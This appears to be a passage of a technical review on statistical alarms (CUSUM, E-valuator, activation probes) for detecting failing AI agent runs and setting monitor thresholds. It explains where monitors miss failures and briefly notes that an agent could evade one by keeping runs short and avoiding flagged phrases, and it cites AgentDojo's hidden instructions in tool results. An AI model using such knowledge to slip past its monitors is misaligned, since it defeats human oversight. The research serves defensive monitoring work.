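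CURA is a preprint with no peer-reviewed venue listed, and its evidence comes from 71 failures of one system on one benchmark. When a stronger model did the planning, the old limit caused about three times as many false alarms. On a smaller agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, adding CURA's other signals to run length slightly worsened the ranking of runs. Kumar and colleagues make no claim about agents that try to evade the monitor, because such an agent could keep its runs short and avoid the listed phrases. They advise against ever training an agent against its monitor.

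### How many steps remain after a fault

Detection timing is easier to judge for Dubey's monitor, because many of its test runs contain faults inserted at a known step. The collection has 2,823 runs from three local language models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The monitor forecasts three groups of measurements (the text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and the actions) and runs a separate CUSUM on the forecast errors of each. It raises an alarm when any of the three sums reaches a shared limit. In simulations, keeping the sums separate mattered more than the choice of forecasting network.

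Dubey compared this monitor with the Mahalanobis distance, which judges each step separately and has no memory. Over 1,002 runs with inserted faults, the forecasting monitor detected 645 and the distance 429. The gap depended on how many steps remained after the fault began:

| Steps left after the fault | Advantage in detection rate |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | +0.09 |
| 4 to 8 | +0.14 |
| 9 or more | +0.40 |

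The theory predicts this, since a rule with memory needs several changed scores before it can gain an advantage over a rule without one. The relation is weak for individual runs, with a correlation of 0.25. On two collections of short runs, a memoryless distance based on the change from one step to the next ranked runs better than the forecasting monitor.

A comparison between two agents supports the same explanation. At the same permitted false-alarm rate, the monitor detected 57% of faults in runs with a Qwen model and 38% in runs with Gemini. The median number of steps left after the fault was 8 for Qwen and 4 for Gemini. Among runs with similar numbers of steps left, the monitor detected 56% of faults with Qwen and 53% with Gemini.

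Many real failures may leave even less time. Dubey also tested the monitor on AFTraj-2K, another research group's collection of agent runs. Of its 771 failures, 61% ended within three steps of the labelled onset, and only 53 left nine or more steps. The monitor had a respectable AUROC of 0.745, but with the false-alarm rate capped at 5% it detected only 4.8% of failures, about as many as random alarms would. It detected half of the failures that left nine or more steps and none of those that left three or fewer.

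These figures depend on where annotators put the onset. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, a rule that always names the last step as decisive agrees with the labels for 67% to 96% of failures, but it did little better than chance when the researchers could confirm the decisive step by replaying the run. Some failures labeled as starting at the last step may therefore have begun earlier, and a monitor might have had more time than the labels suggest.

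The timing results are also no use without a suitable baseline. The monitor that raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs after moving from Qwen to Llama had an AUROC of 0.527 on Llama, which is close to guessing. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, caused false alarms even without a change of model. With a baseline from runs at the same high temperature, 36% of healthy runs still triggered a false alarm.

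### Corrupted content and simpler checks

Dubey's monitor responds mainly to what an agent does. It detected between 48% and 100% of loops, depending on the collection of runs, but at most 20% of cases in which a tool returned the wrong document and between 5% and 50% of cases in which it returned garbled data. An agent can read a wrong document without changing its behaviour.

Adding nine measurements of the returned content, such as its similarity to the query, raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58%. The method still cannot detect a plausible wrong number, because nothing in the run distinguishes it from a correct one.

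Dubey then tried checks that use no statistics. One recalculates the total the agent stated from the tool results it received, and another confirms that it made every call the task required. On the same runs and at the normal temperature, the results were:

| Method | Failures detected | False alarms in healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| Recalculated total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
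| Recalculated total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so the results are biased in the checks' favour. On 120 later runs, the unchanged checks had detection rates of 54% and 93%, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.6%, at 95% confidence.

These two checks examine what the agent has done by the end of the run, so they catch a bad answer before delivery but give little warning. A third check compares each tool result with the formats the tool can return. It detected 46% of the corrupted-content faults and raised no alarm in 1,825 healthy runs. Of its 218 alarms, 215 came within one step of the fault, and a rule that accumulates small deviations is unlikely to be as fast.

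Going back to an earlier step and naming the failed check, without giving the right answer, repaired 45% of the wrong runs, compared with 16% for trying again from the same step. The checks suit tasks with a total to recalculate and a known list of required calls, but many agent tasks have neither. Where the checks apply, they should come before any statistical monitor.

The behavioural monitor had more trouble with faults that arose naturally than with inserted ones. In 30 runs at high temperature, 11 failed on their own. Seven of those stopped without an answer, and a five-line check for an empty final step caught all seven. The monitor caught one of the three in which the agent made up a count. These numbers are very small, and all of Dubey's results come from a single-author preprint with no stated venue, so other groups need to repeat them.

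### E-valuator and single thresholds

CUSUM is used to find the step at which a run went wrong. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether the run as a whole resembles successful or failed runs. A second model, called a verifier, scores each step, and the method calculates the likelihood ratio of the scores so far for a failing run against a successful one.

The ratio comes from logistic regression classifiers, one for each step number. Each uses all the scores up to its step to estimate the chance that the run will succeed. The ratio is the estimated odds of failure divided by the odds before the run began. For example, if 70% of runs succeed, the initial odds of failure are 3 to 7. If the classifier puts the chance of success at 20% after five steps, the odds of failure are 4 to 1, and the ratio is 4 ÷ (3/7), or about 9.3.

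If the ratio were exact, it would be an e-process, and raising an alarm when it reached 20 would cause false alarms in at most 5% of successful runs. In this example, the ratio reaches 20 when the estimated chance of success falls to about 10%. The logarithm of the exact ratio would also grow faster on average in failing runs than that of any other e-process. The method needs no resets to catch late failures, because the classifier also learns from runs that go wrong late.

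The classifier is only an estimate, so Sadhuka and colleagues recommend calibrating the limit on separate successful runs. Unlike CURA's alarm, E-valuator also needs labelled failures to train the classifier.

On six datasets with three agents, they report more detections and better control of false alarms than with the verifier's raw or calibrated scores. On one dataset, stopping runs at the alarm preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. Their paper is also a preprint.

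Schirmer and colleagues were less favourable in a 2026 workshop paper. The two e-process monitors in their comparison, described earlier, were both versions of E-valuator. The version using the theoretical threshold exceeded its false-alarm limit, while the one calibrated on successful runs stayed within it. On mathematics problems, both raised their alarms later than single thresholds did.

Sadhuka and colleagues found that E-valuator stopped failing runs earlier than a threshold did. Schirmer and colleagues used different tasks and verifiers, and they averaged the delay only over the failures that each monitor detected, so a monitor that caught additional failures late would look slower. Neither study shows which method is faster in general.

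The quality of the scores mattered more than the rule. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with the generating model's own word probabilities, detection fell from above 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm rate near 30%. Other results also suggest that these probabilities are a weak signal. Dubey removed them from the monitor without losing AUROC, and Kumar and colleagues found that they predicted failure only because they were related to run length.

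### Alarms from a model's internal activations

Someone who runs the model can also monitor its activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict something from these activations. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, published in the proceedings of a conference on distributed artificial intelligence, Gao (2026) asks when a good probe makes a usable alarm.

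The first requirement is to count false alarms per task instead of per score. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of ten independent scores in a safe task, it has about a 40% chance of raising at least one during the task. The second requirement is to have enough independent safe tasks for calibration, and repeated runs of one task do not count as independent. In a test on web tasks, Gao had only 23 suitable examples, which was too few even for a 10% false-alarm limit. The method therefore set no threshold, so the absence of false alarms in that test is not evidence that it works.

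The third requirement is that calibration tasks resemble deployment tasks. Gao tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. The probe used the model's activations just after such a result to predict whether the agent would carry out the instructions. Each case consisted of up to ten attempts at the same task, a deliberately demanding test that differs from monitoring a single run.

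One probe reached an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts, but with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instructions. Gao had required 40 such cases in advance, but two more would hardly have changed the result. A second probe, with its threshold set for 10% false alarms, raised them in 18.7% of safe cases, or 20.0% when combined with text features. If the test cases had resembled the calibration cases, the probability of an excess as large as the second probe's would have been only about 0.2%.

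AUROC doesn't show these problems because it averages over all thresholds, most of which cause far too many false alarms. A probe can rank most pairs of safe and dangerous cases correctly even when a few safe cases score higher than nearly all the dangerous ones. A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms on those few would miss nearly all the dangerous cases.

Activations did help in two simpler tasks. Adding them to text features raised detection at the 5% setting from 38% to 64% for high-stakes requests and from 61% to 72% for requests a model would refuse. Both results fell short of Gao's 80% target.

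None of this shows whether an alarm comes before the failure begins. De Negri and colleagues tested that on single responses from three small language models, which sometimes repeat themselves in a loop until they reach the length limit. A language model marked where each loop began, and people checked the test cases. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that at most 5% of healthy responses in the calibration data raised an alarm.

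A rule that raises an alarm only when a response reaches the length limit had a nearly perfect AUROC, because every looping response reaches that limit, but its alarm always comes too late to be useful as a warning. Probes trained to respond from 256 tokens before the loop were much better at giving early warning. For Apertus and Llama, the first alarm came before the loop in most of the responses that had an alarm, with a median lead of 137 to 232 tokens. For Mistral, the third model, most first alarms came after the loop had begun.

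Simple measures of repetition or of the model's confidence warned little more often than random alarms. For Apertus, choosing a probe by its AUROC would have selected one that flagged less than a third as many of the 256 tokens before the loop as the best probe did.

Accumulating evidence across tokens can still speed up detection once a failure is under way. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses a CUSUM with a learned statistic to detect when a response begins to contain invented claims. At the same false-alarm rate, the CUSUM took 11 to 13 tokens to raise an alarm, compared with 31 for a linear classifier that judges each token separately. These delays cover only the cases that each method detected. The theoretical minimum was about 1.3 tokens at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

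## How would one set the rule for a given stream of scores?

Suppose a monitor produces one score a minute. The operator will accept one false alarm in 30 days, and the smallest lasting shift worth an alarm is 1 standard deviation. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the average run length (ARL) should be 43,200 scores.

The needs of the application would be a better starting point than textbook limits. In *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024) advise choosing the average run length (ARL) based on the consequences of false and missed alarms in the application. They observe that most research uses an ARL of 200 or 370. At one score a minute, an ARL of 370 means a false alarm about every six hours.

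### The CUSUM for a lasting shift

For a shift of 1, k is 0.5, and the limit that guarantees the ARL is ln 43,200, or 10.7. After the change, the statistic rises by an average of 0.5 a minute, so the first-order estimate of the delay is about 21 minutes.

This limit is higher than necessary. By Siegmund's approximation, its ARL is about 190 days. The CUSUM tables from the software company SAS stop at an ARL of 2,553 for k = 0.5, so the operator has to use Siegmund's formula or a simulation. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, calls the formula quite accurate for k up to about 1. Setting the ARL to 43,200 in the formula gives h = 8.8 and a mean delay of 18 minutes.

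### Adding a temporary threat

Suppose the operator is also worried about a disturbance that raises the scores by 1.5 standard deviations for only 15 minutes. A simple limit for a moving average is 4.07 times the average's own standard deviation, which a normal variable exceeds about once in 43,200 draws.

| Rule | Limit | Chance of being over the limit when the threat ends |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute average | 4.07 | 96% |
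| 120-minute average | 4.07 | 2% |
| CUSUM, guaranteed limit | 10.7 | 87% |
| CUSUM, Siegmund's limit | 8.8 | 94% |

When the threat ends, both windows contain all 15 raised scores. These lift the shorter window's average by 5.8 of its standard deviations and the longer window's by only 2.1. The CUSUM has risen by 15 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.9.

All four figures assume independent normal scores and a known baseline. The CUSUM figures also assume that the sum starts at zero and never resets, so the true chances are somewhat higher. The limit of 4.07 is too strict because successive averages overlap. Allowing for the overlap lowers the limit to about 3.9 for the 15-minute average and about 3.45 for the 120-minute average, which raises their chances to about 97% and 8%.

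Zwetsloot and colleagues say that a limit on single scores is usually recommended for temporary shifts. That advice suits brief, large disturbances, but here a threshold of 4.07 on single scores would detect only 7% of the threats. The CUSUM with h = 8.8 does nearly as well as the matched average and also covers the lasting shift, so one rule is enough for both temporary and lasting shifts.

### Sharing the false-alarm budget among streams

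If the operator monitors 100 streams and still accepts one false alarm in 30 days overall, each stream may have one in 3,000 days. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend this kind of adjustment when many charts run at once. Dividing the allowed rate equally keeps the overall rate within the target however the streams depend on one another. It raises each limit by ln 100, or 4.6, which adds about 9 minutes of delay.

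| Streams | CUSUM limit h | Mean delay, lasting shift of 1 (minutes) | Over the limit when the 15-minute threat ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 18 | 94% |
| 10 | 11.1 | 23 | 84% |
| 100 | 13.4 | 27 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 15.7 | 32 | 43% |

The extra delay is modest for a lasting shift, but the temporary threat often ends before the sum can reach the higher limit.

Raising an alarm when any stream crosses its limit works best if a fault affects only a few streams. If it affects many, adding up the streams' CUSUMs is more effective, according to *Efficient Global Monitoring Statistics for High-Dimensional Data* (2017). With pooling, making false alarms rarer also adds less delay. *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (2016) simulated schemes that add up only the stronger signals. A tenfold increase in the ARL barely lengthened their delay when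 at least five streams changed.

### Checking the healthy record

The operator should check whether healthy scores are correlated before relying on these limits, because Bourazas warns that correlation can severely distort the ARL. With h = 8.8, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring scores would cut the ARL from 30 days to a few hours.

Restoring it would take a limit of about 25. The mean delay for the lasting shift would then be about 47 minutes, and the CUSUM would be over its limit at the end of only about 7% of the temporary threats, compared with about 29% for the 15-minute average. Monitoring forecast errors, the standard remedy, wouldn't restore the detection speed, so strong correlation may mean that the operator needs a better score.

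Daily cycles cause similar problems. Suppose harmless traffic raises the scores by half a standard deviation for several hours every afternoon. During those hours the CUSUM no longer tends to fall, and on average it reaches 8.8 after about 100 minutes.

*FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta handles such cycles in a system that monitors about 800,000 series, such as processor use and throughput, for slowdowns caused by software changes. The system tests each suspicious series for autocorrelation. If it finds a cycle, it splits the series into the cycle, a trend and a remainder, and checks whether the shift remains without the cycle. A minute-by-minute alarm would have to estimate the cycle from earlier days only.

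The baseline mean is also only an estimate. In *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) found that, even with 1,000 past scores, error in this estimate substantially affected a CUSUM's ARL. In this design, one day of healthy scores gives the mean a standard error of 0.026. If the estimate is too low by that much, the ARL falls from 30 days to 20.

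Their remedy is to draw many artificial samples from the healthy scores and refit the chart to each. For each sample, they compare the limit that seems right for it with the limit that the original scores would require. The spread of these differences shows how much to raise the real limit so that the ARL is at least the target with, say, 90% probability. In their simulations, this increased the detection delay only modestly.

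Some lasting shifts are too small to matter but would still set off this CUSUM. A shift of 0.25 would do so after about 19 hours on average. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, argues that because retraining or replacing a model is expensive, an alarm is justified only when the model's quality has changed by more than a tolerated amount. His rule adds a margin for noise to that amount, allowing for correlated measurements.

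With a CUSUM, the operator can get a similar effect by setting k halfway between the tolerated shift and the shift to detect. For a tolerated shift of 0.25 and a shift to detect of 1, k is 0.625, and h must rise to about 11.4 to keep the ARL at 30 days even when the scores have shifted by 0.25. The mean delay for a shift of 1 then grows from 18 to 30 minutes, and the chance that the CUSUM is over the limit when the temporary threat ends falls to about 67%.

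### Replaying healthy data

Replay means running the complete rule over recorded healthy scores as if they were arriving live. The recording should be separate from the data used to fit the baseline or a forecasting model. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend splitting the healthy data into a training set for the model and a calibration set for the limits.

Ninety days of healthy scores would contain only about three false alarms at the intended limit, too few to set that limit accurately. Lower limits produce many more false alarms. In the SAS tables for k = 0.5, the ARL is 335 at h = 4, 931 at h = 5 and 2,553 at h = 6, so 90 days would give roughly 390, 140 and 50 false alarms. Each extra unit of h multiplies the ARL by about 2.7. The operator can therefore plot the logarithm of the observed ARL against h and extend the line to an ARL of 43,200. With the SAS figures, the line reaches that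 ARL at h = 8.8.

Real scores may give a line with a different slope, or no straight line if maintenance and other rare events cause some of the alarms. Inspecting the highest peaks one by one helps to find such events. The chosen limit then needs to be tested on fresh data. In simulations, *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) fits limits to 800 healthy runs, then measures the ARL on 1,500 new runs without adjusting the limits further.

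### Injecting changes of known size and length

Replay measures false alarms, but the operator also needs to know what the rule detects. For this design, one could add 1 to all recorded scores after a random minute, or 1.5 to the scores in a random 15-minute period, and repeat this at different times of day. The mean delay should be close to 18 minutes and the detection rate about 94% or higher. With 200 injections, the measured rate would be accurate to about three percentage points.

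Changing the system's inputs tests both the rule and the score, whereas adding a constant to the scores tests only the rule. The score may respond less to a real fault than the operator assumes. *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024) describes an input test on a model that looks for cancer in mammograms. After 60 simulated days of 100 examinations each, the researchers applied a noise filter to the images. This raised the model's specificity, the share of cancer-free cases it correctly clears, from 83.7% to 87.6%, or about 1.6 standard deviations of the daily figure. Over 1,000 repetitions, a two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 detected the change after 4.1 days on average, with about 990 days between false alarms. With k = 1, the delay was 8.9 days.

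They also simulated a drop in the accuracy of a small classifier. The detection delays were within 10% of those calculated for normally distributed data. But with k = 1, false alarms were six to eight times as frequent as in a matching simulation with normally distributed data. So a calculated delay may be fairly accurate even when the calculated ARL is badly wrong.

Injection tests also show how much raising the limit reduces detection. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits clinical risk models for fairness between patient groups, injected a shift into 48 runs at each of three CUSUM limits. Doubling the limit from 4 to 8 baseline standard deviations reduced false alarms from 59 to 11 and detected shifts from 41 to 38. The 59 false alarms came from only 11 of the runs, which suggests that some runs had a poor baseline. The operator should correct those baselines before raising the limit for all runs.

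### After an alarm

Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend writing down in advance how to respond to an alarm. The response may be to stop the process and investigate, or only to watch it more closely, since many processes can't simply be stopped.

*Remedial actions*, part of the measurement guidance from the US standards institute NIST, lists repeating the measurement as the first step, to rule out chance or a glitch. The equivalent here is to reset the CUSUM to zero and keep it running. If the shift of 1 is still present, a second alarm will follow after about 18 minutes on average. If nothing is wrong, the chance of another alarm within an hour is about 0.1%. Without a reset, the sum could stay over the limit long after the scores had returned to normal. After a two-hour shift of 1, it would take more than an hour and a half to fall back below the limit.

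A quiet hour after the reset doesn't prove that the alarm was false, because a temporary threat would also be over by then. Meta's system discards changes that disappear by themselves. Yoon and colleagues report that server failures, load spikes and other passing disturbances would give a typical change-point detector a false-positive rate of 99.7% in their setting. An operator who fears a 15-minute attack can't discard brief changes and has to examine the scores and events recorded during those minutes.

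Someone also has to decide whether a confirmed change is a fault. *The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions* (Daly, 2020) describes a system at the database company MongoDB in which a person reviews every flagged change and passes on those that call for action. If a planned, harmless update caused the change, the operator should estimate a new baseline and set the limit again. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise checking the baseline regularly even without alarms, and treat more frequent false alarms as a possible sign that it is out of date.

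One fault may also set off alarms in many streams. Meta's system groups alarms that probably have the same cause, and its first grouping step often reduces their number about a hundredfold.

### The cost of review and the cost of delay

The operator can now check whether the assumed limit of one false alarm in 30 days is sensible. If a real lasting shift occurs about once in 180 days, the CUSUM raises about six false alarms in that time. Doubling the ARL would save three reviews and delay the one true alarm by 1.4 minutes. It would also lower the detection rate for the temporary threat from 94% to 92%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of a review and the damage a minute of delay or a missed threat can do. SAS describes an economic design method that chooses the settings with the lowest long-run cost, usually by numerical optimisation.

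The threshold h can be lower if false alarms take less work to review. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) warn in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day and often miss the critical ones. They point to a design by the AI company Anthropic, which runs a light check on all traffic and a more compute-intensive analysis only on what that check flags. This cut the extra compute needed for its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1%. If an automatic second check could handle one false alarm a day from the CUSUM, h could fall to 5.4. The mean delay would drop from 18 to 11 minutes, and the detection rate for the temporary threat would rise to 99%.

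Srikumar and Nguyen also recommend heavier monitoring where more is at stake. With 100 streams, the operator could give half the false-alarm budget to the ten that cover the most harmful actions. The operator would then detect 79% of the temporary threats in those ten streams instead of 66%, and 60% in the other 90.
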